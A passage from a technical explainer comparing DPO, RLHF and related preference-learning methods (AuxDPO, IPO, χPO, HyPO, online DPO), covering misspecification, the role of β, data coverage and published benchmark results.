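The policy can express the first part, with βθ = −0.5, and the δs account for the second. Together they reproduce all three choice probabilities exactly, so the fit requires no trade-off between pairs and the counts no longer affect it. In the paper's test, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 2.20 with both the lopsided and the balanced data.

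But −0.50 is the large-β approximation to the RLHF solution. At β = 1, the exact RLHF solution is about −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42. AuxDPO corrected the direction but moved only about half as far as the exact solution.

The language-model experiments used two Llama models and one Qwen model. For the in-domain tests, Gopalan and colleagues trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. For the out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs, and tested on the benchmark. The table shows results on RewardBench 2. Each figure is the percentage change, from the untrained base model, in how often the model gave the preferred answer the higher score.

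| Model | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, out-of-domain | AuxDPO, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO for every model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. The base Llama-3.1-8B model got 25.4% right when it had to generate its answers. Training on UltraFeedback raised this score to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, while in-domain training raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Another method beat AuxDPO in only one setting, an out-of-domain test of the 1B model on MMLU-Pro, where IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, did slightly better.

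These are large gains, but it's hard to tell how much of them comes from repairing misspecification. The experiments included no RLHF policy, so they can't show that AuxDPO moved the models closer to one. The constraint may also prevent AuxDPO from correcting anything in a large model. In the toy example, three answers share one parameter, so many nonzero δs satisfy the constraint. In a fully trained 8B model, each answer has its own gradient with 8 billion entries, and the data contain far fewer answers than that. Unless those gradients are linearly dependent, the constraint forces every δ on the dataset to be zero, and AuxDPO becomes DPO.

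The implementation avoids that outcome by replacing the constraint with a penalty on each batch and adding a term that keeps the δs away from zero. Each pair's δ may then work as a separate allowance that changes how hard the loss pushes the policy on that pair. This could be useful regularisation even if it has little to do with the geometry.

A more direct test is to vary the model's capacity, which Gopalan and colleagues did by freezing different fractions of the network, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They report that accuracy generally rose as more of the network became trainable, with little gain beyond 75%, and that AuxDPO's advantage was significant when only the last layer, or a small add-on to it, could change. One would expect this if misspecification contributed to DPO's problems. AuxDPO also uses more memory. For the 8B model, most of the GPUs reserved about 81 GiB, compared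 with 26 GiB for DPO.

### What if the reward model is limited too?

So far we have made the generous assumption that RLHF has an accurate reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, by Shi, Song and colleagues, does not assume this. It compares the methods by true expected reward minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. A reward model is called strong if it can express the true reward, and a policy model is called strong if it can express the ideal policy π\*.

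| | Strong policy model | Weak policy model |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong reward model** | Equal: both reach π\* | RLHF at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Weak reward model** | DPO at least as good, sometimes better | Either can be better |

With a strong reward model and a weak policy model, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can express. DPO's projection can produce a different policy. Shi and colleagues prove this with the one-parameter policy from the previous example, but with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of answers. The data favour answers 1 and 2 equally over answer 3, so their effects on θ cancel and DPO's policy stays equal to the reference model at any β, with an expected reward of 0.67. At β = 0.1, RLHF's policy concentrates on either answer 1 or answer 2 and has an expected reward of almost 1.

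This failure is milder than the one Gopalan and colleagues found, since DPO's policy stays at the reference model instead of getting worse. It also appears in a different range of β. The first-order effect of θ on reward is zero, so RLHF also stays at the reference model until β falls below about one third, and an analysis limited to large β would not reveal the failure.

DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is weak and the policy model is strong. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score answer 3 as the average of its scores for answers 1 and 2. The best fit to the comparisons gives all three answers the same score, which leaves RLHF with no reward differences to optimise. DPO does not have this restriction, so it reaches π\*.

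RLHF and DPO can still produce the same policy when neither the reward model nor the policy class can express the true reward. If the reward model can express the implicit rewards of the policy class and no others, RLHF's first stage performs the same weighted projection as DPO, and its second stage returns the policy with that implicit reward. In the example with rewards 2, 3 and 1, RLHF avoids the bad θ that DPO reaches only because its reward model can express more than its policy can.

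If one class is larger than the other, neither method is better in general. In one construction, the reward model can produce only one set of scores, which is wrong, yet RLHF still beats DPO by 0.73 to 0.67. In another, the reward model is more flexible than the policy, but it doubles the true reward gap, so RLHF moves too far from the reference model. These contrived cases prove that either method can do better, but they don't show how often each does.

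### Which limitation is more likely?

InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion, which might suggest that the reward model is usually the weak one. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy picks one token at a time, and the ideal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(q\*/β), where q\* is the reward itself at the last token and, at every earlier token,

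q\* = β log E[exp(q\*(next token)/β)],

with the average taken over the reference model's next tokens. To choose the first word of a proof well, the policy has to anticipate how the proofs that begin with that word tend to turn out. The reward model only has to check the proof once it exists. At equal size, then, misspecification should be more common in the policy than in the reward model, which is the situation that favours RLHF.

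DPO is sometimes run online, with the current policy writing new pairs and people or a reward model labelling them. This changes the counts n in Proposition 1, so the projection gives more weight to the answers the policy now produces. Online DPO can help when both models are equally limited. Shi and colleagues give an example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and a cap on how far the policy can move. Ordinary DPO stops at a policy that gives the best answer 59% of the time, whereas online DPO reaches the cap and gives it 87% of the time. But reweighting the projection doesn't enlarge the policy class. With two equally good answers and one bad one, online DPO stayed at the reference model even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to bring its gradient close to RLHF's.

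The experiments behind these cases are small. Shi and colleagues used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on a safety dataset, with another GPT-2-large model as the true reward and three seeds per run. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and the true reward, while online DPO did better with the full policy and the weak reward model. With both weakened, RLHF did worse than online DPO, which they attribute to the reward model being more limited than the policy. In the runs with the true reward, RLHF was given the reward model instead of learning it from comparisons, so these runs test the second stage of RLHF more than the whole method.

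### Learning a simple reward from limited data

Even if the reward model and the policy are both strong, DPO may need more data than reward learning. Shi and colleagues study two-token answers whose reward depends on d features, of which only k matter for the first token. Reward learning can exploit this sparsity by fitting a model with few nonzero weights. DPO can't, because its policy must also encode how good the second token is likely to be after each first token, and that quantity can depend on all d features.

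When a reward model is fitted to n comparisons by searching for the best k of d features, the squared error in its learned reward differences is at most of order k log(d)/n. For DPO, the error is at least of order d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these bounds are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

The practical advantage is probably smaller. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that between 4.2% and 7.5% of features matter in a working reward model. With 4,096 features and 5% in use, k log(d) is about 1,700, so the two bounds differ by a factor of only 2.4. Searching for the best k features is also computationally hard. The paper offers an efficient alternative that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but its guarantee is only of order √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies once n is at least about d², where the efficient method's guarantee is no better than DPO's.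 Standard reward-model training doesn't exploit sparsity, and its guarantee is of order d/n. The proof covers only two-token answers, though the researchers expect the intuition to hold for longer ones.

Their experiment doesn't depend on those estimators. They trained GPT-2-large as an ordinary reward model and with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. They did this once with labels for the better answer and once with labels for the safer one. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. The ordinary reward model was more data-efficient than DPO on both kinds of label. This supports the broader claim that a reward is easier to learn directly than through a policy, whether or not sparsity is the reason.

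## Does β keep the model near its reference when data are limited?

When every pair of answers has many labels, β sets how far DPO moves the policy from the reference model, as it does in RLHF. Most datasets contain far less data. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) points out that some public ones have only two answers and a single label for each prompt. Every pair then seems to have a unanimous winner, and almost all possible answers to the prompt are missing. Both features weaken β's control over how far the policy moves from the reference model, even if every label is correct.

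### Labels that all point the same way

When all the labels on a pair agree, DPO's loss pushes the margin towards infinity. The margin is β times the change in the pair's log-odds since the start of training, so an infinite margin requires an infinite change whether β is 0.1 or 100. The optimal policy therefore gives the losing answer zero probability. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

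This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labels on the pair will all agree 52% of the time.

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy with three possible answers and one parameter for each. The dataset had one label for each pair, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always giving A at every β they tried. If the last label had favoured C instead, the labels would have formed a cycle, the best margins would all have been zero, and DPO would have stayed at the reference model at every β.

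A milder version of the problem is far more common. An answer that never wins a comparison has zero probability at DPO's optimum. If each answer in a dataset appears in only one pair, half of the answers never win.

In practice training is finite, though, and β affects how quickly the policy drifts. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the log-odds of one pair whose labels all agree. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the margin m after training satisfies m + e^m = 1 + β²t. The table gives the resulting change in the log-odds, m/β.

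| t | Change in log-odds, β = 0.1 | Change in log-odds, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 92 | 25 |

In the long run, a larger β slows the policy's drift from its reference but does not stop it. Early in training, a larger β moves the policy further, because β also multiplies the gradient. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients, remove most of this early effect. How far the policy moves at a given β therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

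Hu and colleagues similarly argue that DPO models still resemble their reference models in practice because early stopping, weight decay and the limits of the network keep training from reaching the degenerate optimum. But such constraints, like misspecification, can also make DPO's solution differ from RLHF's. In a three-answer test, the two methods produced almost identical policies without a weight-decay penalty, but the policies moved apart as the researchers increased the same penalty in both objectives.

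In RLHF the reward model's ideal gap is infinite too, but in practice its training stops at a finite gap, and β is applied afterwards. If the gap is 4, RLHF changes the log-odds by 4/β, so raising β reduces the change. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting of the reward model is crucial to keeping RLHF's policy near the reference model, and that DPO loses it by skipping the reward model. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't include RLHF. Stopping DPO early also leaves a finite margin, so the two methods may differ only in degree.

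### IPO's finite target

To fix the problem, Azar and colleagues changed what the policy maximises. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect reward an answer according to the log-odds that people prefer it to other answers. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the share of people who prefer an answer from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3.

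**Identity preference optimisation** (IPO) sets an answer's reward to the untransformed probability that people prefer it to an answer drawn at random from the distribution that produced the data. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the best policy can't change the log-odds between any two answers by more than 1/β from their value under the reference model.

IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its loss on a pair is, up to a constant factor,

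(h − 1/(2β))², with h = log[π(y_w|x)/πref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/πref(y_l|x)].

Here h is the change in the pair's log-odds from the reference model, which DPO multiplies by β to get the margin. The IPO loss is lowest at h = 5 when β = 0.1 and at h = 1 when β = 0.5, and it rises if h goes above that value.

If the reference model gives two answers equally often and everyone prefers the first, DPO's optimum gives the first answer every time, at any β. With IPO, β again controls the distance from the reference model. IPO's optimum gives the first answer with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10.

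The drawback is that minimising the IPO loss no longer gives the standard RLHF optimum. If people choose y_w with probability p and the data reflect this, the best h for a single pair is (2p − 1)/(2β). For p = 0.73 this is 0.23/β, whereas DPO and RLHF change the log-odds by 1/β. At the same β, IPO therefore keeps the model closer to its reference than DPO does, even when the data are good enough for DPO to reach the RLHF optimum.

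*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss limits how far the ratio of the two answers' probabilities can move, but not how far each probability can. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that IPO is equivalent to a KL-regularised objective when the sampling distribution gives every answer some probability. Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that IPO has infinitely many solutions if one answer never appears in a comparison, and DPO has the same problem.

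### Answers that nobody compared

Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and the dataset compares only A with B. The table shows three policies that all make A three times as likely as B.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Odds of A against B | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.16, 0.36 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 3 | 0.15 |
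| 0.03, 0.01, 0.96 | 3 | 0.91 |

All three have the same DPO loss, even though the last one almost always gives an answer nobody has judged. Changing β affects which odds between A and B fit the labels best, but neither β nor more labels on A and B can determine the probability of C.

RLHF's penalty is averaged over the policy's own answers, so it does differ between these policies. The third policy writes C 96% of the time, so C dominates its penalty, which is 0.76β higher than the second policy's.

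This protection is only partial, because the reward model still has to score C without any data on it. At β = 0.1, a score 0.35 above A's is enough for RLHF to make C 32 times as likely as A. At β = 1, C's score would have to be 3.5 above A's to have the same effect. A larger β therefore makes RLHF less sensitive to reward errors on unfamiliar answers, but DPO's β has no such effect here.

Many policies can have the same DPO loss, and training could in principle settle on a harmless one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes a simulation in which it didn't. A small recurrent network made a series of three-way choices, and the dataset contained one preference between two sequences of choices. The network was first trained to imitate the preferred sequence, then trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC, a similar method with a hinge loss. With all three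 losses, both sequences in the dataset became less likely, and substantial probability moved to sequences outside it.

DPO can raise the probability of an answer that appears in none of the comparisons, and this can be a good thing. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely answers whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The policy's log-probabilities are linear in these features, up to a shared constant. Suppose the data compare only the second and third answers, and people prefer the second. Making the second answer 2.7 times as likely as the third changes the three probabilities to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so both labelled answers become less likely and only the first becomes more likely. DPO has generalised well if the first answer really is the best, but it has promoted a bad answer if the true reward doesn't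 follow the features. The loss is the same in both cases.

### How much coverage does each method need?

Song and colleagues turn this contrast into a theorem about coverage, which they measure by the ratio π(y|x)/πref(y|x). A high ratio means the policy often gives answers that are rare in data drawn from the reference model. **Global coverage** means that some constant C bounds this ratio for every policy that training could produce.

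Suppose DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on answers drawn from the reference model. With global coverage, DPO falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective by at most about C√ε. Without global coverage, the shortfall has no finite bound, because some policies with the same small error have an objective value of minus infinity.

The counterexample has two answers that the reference model gives and a third that it never gives. If DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are both 0.01 too low, the policy's probabilities for them are too low by a factor of exp(−0.01/β). The third answer gets the missing probability, which is 1% at β = 1 and 9.5% at β = 0.1. Since the reference model never gives that answer, the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite.

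A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the divergence can't be infinite. But C can still be so large that the bound isn't much use. If the least likely answer has a log-probability of −42, C can exceed 10^18. We can therefore infer very little from a small average error on familiar answers about how often DPO will give unfamiliar ones.

In RLHF, β does firmly limit how far the policy can move from the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. This is because the best policy's penalty, β times the KL divergence, can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference model, which is at most 2R. RLHF therefore needs coverage only of policies within that distance.

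With R = 1, the limit is 4 nats at β = 0.5 and 20 nats at β = 0.1. A model can still get much worse within 20 nats, and Song and colleagues note that the probability ratio can grow exponentially even when the KL divergence is bounded. They also acknowledge that the counterexample applies to RLHF if the reward model's scores are unbounded. They separate the two methods because reinforcement learning normally clips or rescales rewards, whereas nothing in DPO bounds the implicit reward.

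Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds an explicit KL penalty to the DPO loss. It estimates the penalty from unlabelled answers generated by the current policy. The table shows the results for summarising Reddit posts with two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
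|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and produced better summaries. It also drifted less than DPO when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one. Unlike DPO, HyPO requires generating text during training.

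### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is itself too weak. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to one in a hundred. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.08 nats, although a typical dataset would contain almost no evidence about that answer. The χ² divergence,

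½ E[(π(y|x)/πref(y|x) − 1)²], averaged over answers from πref,

is about 50. It responds to the ratio itself, where KL responds to the ratio's logarithm.

**χ² preference optimisation** (χPO) changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/πref) with π/πref + log(π/πref) and clips the margin to a fixed range. For answers that have become less likely than under the reference model, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves much like DPO. For answers that have become much more likely, the ratio dominates and the penalty for further increases rises quickly. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. Under χPO's penalty, the limit is about 11 times, ignoring constant factors.

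The guarantee assumes n pairs of answers drawn from the reference model, with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the implicit rewards are bounded and that the network can express χPO's ideal policy. Choose any policy π\* as a standard, and let C now be the average of π\*/πref over π\*'s own answers. With high probability, χPO's expected reward falls short of π\*'s by at most roughly

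√(C/n) + βC + 1/(βn),

leaving out factors for the size of the policy class and the range of the rewards. The second term is the cost of staying too close to the reference model, and the third is the cost of trusting limited data too far. The best β shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data calls for half the β.

χPO can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which every β makes DPO either over-optimise or stay unacceptably close to the reference model. They also show that a popular patch, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, doesn't give the same guarantee unless the policy class has a convexity property that language models lack.

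The guarantee is less practical than it looks. One omitted factor grows exponentially with the range of the rewards and reaches about 22,000 for a range of 5. The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. A choice of β that doesn't need C has a weaker guarantee, with C in place of √C. The assumption about the network also rules out the misspecification described in the previous section, and the assumption about the labels rules out flipped labels.

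χPO doesn't solve the example with A, B and C either. At β = 0.5, it gives (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) a margin of 1.15 and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) a margin of 0.58, so their losses do differ. But (0.036, 0.004, 0.96) also has a margin of 1.15. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes pairs drawn from the reference model, and C would then appear in many of them. χPO limits how much a rare answer can gain, but it can't make up for missing comparisons of a common one.

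### What happens when β varies

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF also appears with DPO, IPO and SLiC. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

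β clearly affected how far the models moved during one epoch, with smaller values ending at larger KL divergences. Runs with a small β were often at their best after only 25% of the data, and got worse as training continued and the divergence kept growing. This fits the calculation for one-sided labels, in which β slows the drift but training time matters too.

IPO ended at lower KL divergences than DPO for the same β, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. One would expect this from a loss with a finite target. The 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did at the same β, and it over-optimised almost immediately. A value of β that keeps one model near its reference can be too small for another.

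In DPO training, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. Choosing β therefore requires judging the answers that the model writes.

These models are small by current standards, but a low β can also ruin DPO on a stronger one. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model, on about 209,000 preference pairs without adding label noise. They tried seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002 and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. DPO did best at about β = 0.02, a fifth of the usual default, and deteriorated sharply below that, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002.

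The peak at β = 0.02 may not carry over to other settings. The sweep used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times the rate that Dutulescu and colleagues used for DPO in their main comparison. With a lower learning rate, β could probably be smaller before DPO collapsed. The benchmarks measure ability, so they can show when DPO damages a model, but they don't measure human preference or how far the model has moved from its reference.

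The paper introduces GAW-PO, which multiplies the log-ratio of each token in the rejected answer by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is low when discouraging the token would interfere with learning the preferred answer. At β = 0.002, where DPO collapsed, GAW-PO had its best average score, 47.8, compared with 39.9 for the model before preference training. Giving every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, was enough to score 45.7.

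Coverage may partly explain why even the uniform weight worked so well. In DPO, lowering the log-probabilities of both answers by 10 leaves the loss unchanged, so probability can move to other answers. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected answer, the same change lowers the margin by about 5β and raises the loss. Dutulescu and colleagues' explanation is that DPO at a small β suppresses correct content in rejected answers. The higher score with tailored weights supports this explanation, and both effects could contribute.

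A single β is also a compromise across prompts, because some need a large change from the reference model and others need none. Hu and colleagues prove that if a loss such as DPO's or IPO's improves the policy where the reference model is poor, it must make the policy worse where the reference model is already ideal. An ideal model, in their sense, gives answers in proportion to how much people like them. RLHF doesn't aim for this, so the theorem matters only to those who want that variety in their model's answers.

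### Why β differs between recipes

Some training recipes divide each answer's log-probability or log-ratio by its number of tokens, so that long answers don't count for more than short ones. This changes the meaning of β. For a 200-token answer, a length-normalised β of 10 multiplies the answer's total log-probability or log-ratio by 10/200, or 0.05. For a 1,000-token answer, it multiplies the total by 0.01. Matching DPO's usual β of 0.1 would take a normalised β of 20 for the shorter answer and 100 for the longer one. If the two answers in a pair have different lengths, no single normalised β matches 0.1 for both.

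Dutulescu and colleagues' open recipe uses a β of 0.1 for DPO and 10 for SimPO, a length-normalised method. The larger value doesn't mean stronger regularisation. SimPO divides β by the answer's length, so for any answer longer than 100 tokens it multiplies the total log-probability by less than DPO's 0.1. SimPO also has no reference model, so its β can't keep the policy close to one.

The same β can set different targets even without length normalisation. Dutulescu and colleagues also used 0.1 for IPO, because the original paper gives no recipe for language models. In Azar and colleagues' version of the loss, this sets a target of 5 for the change in log-odds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses a version with a target of 1 for the margin, which at β = 0.1 means a change of 10 in log-odds. Anyone borrowing a β from another recipe would also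 need to copy the loss, the learning rate and the length of training, and then measure the KL divergence on the new policy's own answers.

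## How do DPO and RLHF compare when both are trained and measured?

In most published comparisons, RLHF produces a better model than ordinary DPO. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a typical result on HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant dialogues. GPT-4 preferred the PPO-trained model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO-trained model's 30%, with ties in the other 28%.

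A comparison like this changes several things at once. Unlike DPO, RLHF uses an explicit reward model. It also trains on fresh samples, meaning answers the policy has just written, while DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Researchers may also have tuned one method more carefully than the other. Any of these differences could produce the gap, and experiments from 2024 onwards partly separate their effects.

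### What fresh samples add

Online DPO uses fresh samples too. It usually trains on a better and a worse answer from several that the policy has written.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that wrote the training answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and, separately, on real users' chat prompts. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In online DPO, the current policy wrote them at every step, and in semi-online DPO, they updated the answering model only every few steps. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO that samples a group of answers and favours those that score above the group's average.

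For every method, the same program checked the answers to mathematics problems and the same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the chat answers. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4) and the score on Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o).

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
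| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (every 10 steps) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline and online DPO used the same loss and the same source of scores, so the gap between them, 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval 2, comes mainly from fresh samples. The choice between DPO and reinforcement learning mattered much less. Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other in mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks. The samples didn't have to be very fresh, and updating the model that generated them only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500.

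Some of the 30 points in the chat results could come from exploiting the reward model. Athene-RM-8B tends to give long answers higher scores, and the policies' answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this, but that may not have removed the effect entirely. They also used only one starting model.

The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. *Humanline* (2025) cites work in which PPO, trained on a static dataset, performed about as well as offline DPO. It also cites two studies in which online DPO closed much, but not all, of the gap with PPO.

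One reason for the benefit is that coverage improves during training. As the policy gets better, its samples include more good answers, and comparisons between them are more informative. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this process and proves a lower bound for any method that uses only samples from the initial policy. The difference in overhead can be exponential.

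Fresh samples aren't always better, however. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained models with DPO for two rounds, using either the policy's own answers or answers from elsewhere in each round. Based on the results, it proposes that training has two stages, with outside answers more effective early on and the policy's own answers more effective later. This makes sense if a weak policy rarely writes an answer worth imitating.

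### What fresh samples do to β

Training on fresh samples can also partly replace β. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) varied β between 0 and 1 for a language model that had to answer requests about sound in a fixed format. Offline DPO often broke the format when β was low. GRPO followed it 100% of the time, even with β at zero, because any malformed answer immediately received a reward of −1.

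A format error is easy to detect, so this is weak evidence about mistakes that a reward model would miss. But it shows that a low β is dangerous in offline DPO partly because nothing else in the training corrects answers outside the dataset.

β can also have a different meaning in online DPO. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that keeping the reference model fixed raised the risk that answers would collapse to very short ones. Updating the reference model along with the policy reduced that risk. β then ties the policy to a recent copy of itself, and the total distance from the original model can keep growing.

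### Why should a reward model help at all?

In standard RLHF, the fresh samples are judged by a reward model trained on the same comparisons that DPO uses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a reward model can only lose information about those comparisons. Sampling from the policy can't add any information about what people prefer unless people judge the samples.

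Under ideal conditions, RLHF provably maximises the same likelihood as DPO, though less directly, and the two end at the same policy if the reward model can represent all of the policies' implicit rewards and no others.

The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. It assumes exact optimisation and, if there is a reference model, that the network can express the best policies. It doesn't conflict with Song and colleagues' argument that RLHF needs less coverage, because that argument relies on limiting the reward model's scores. It also doesn't conflict with Shi and colleagues' examples of one method beating the other, because those depend on the two classes being different.

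If RLHF still outperforms DPO when the classes match, its advantage must come from something the theorem leaves out. To test whether RLHF does still outperform DPO, Swamy and colleagues made the two methods as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Each reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, used the same set of about 93,000 comparisons, and differed from the policy only in its last layer.

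They also used DPO as the optimiser on both routes, with the same β (0.05) and learning rate. On the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The policy generated all the summaries before the round began, so they were less fresh than the samples in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs.

The online method still did better, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points of win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, when the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. It did better than a second epoch of offline DPO with the same number of training steps.

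### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. Neural networks seem to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. If the rule for judging summaries is fairly simple, a reward model can learn it from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple rule, while DPO must search all policies.

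The theorem doesn't account for this because it covers only which rewards and policies a network can represent, not how many examples the network needs to learn them.

There is some evidence that judging summaries is simple. When Swamy and colleagues had reward models choose the best of several summaries, models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as models of its size, and larger models did no better.

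They also tested four other explanations for the gap.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF stays closer to the reference model | Use the same regularisation on both routes | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Add fresh samples for nearly three times as much data | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Take all training pairs from one model | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy |
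| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | Compare rankings of familiar and unfamiliar answers | The reward model was better on both |

The last result doesn't rule out better generalisation, but the reward model was already better on familiar data, so something more basic than generalisation must be causing the difference.

If RLHF's advantage comes from judging being easier than writing, it should disappear on tasks where the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A model that could judge by this standard would have to know the reference summary, so it could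 also write it. Online DPO gave no improvement here, although an extra epoch of offline DPO gave a small one, so the policy could still improve.

These two results are the best evidence for the explanation, because they show that fresh samples don't always help. But both have other possible causes. Two-word summaries leave a policy little room to move away from the answers in the dataset, so fresh samples would matter less under almost any theory. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries, so its scores may have been poor.

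In another test, all the pairs were summaries from the fine-tuned model, labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from that model only matched offline DPO, since both trained on summaries from the same source and differed mainly in which model labelled them. In this experiment, the explicit reward model improved results only when it scored fresher summaries, sampled from the DPO-trained policy.

The explanation also predicts that RLHF's advantage will vanish with enough data. The steady lead of 10 to 12 points doesn't confirm this, but it doesn't contradict it either, because the full dataset may still be far too small.

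### How well does DPO's implicit reward rank new answers?

The implicit reward can rank any two answers, just as an explicit reward model can. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on the same data with the same loss, starting from six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher reward, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

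| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Unseen pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
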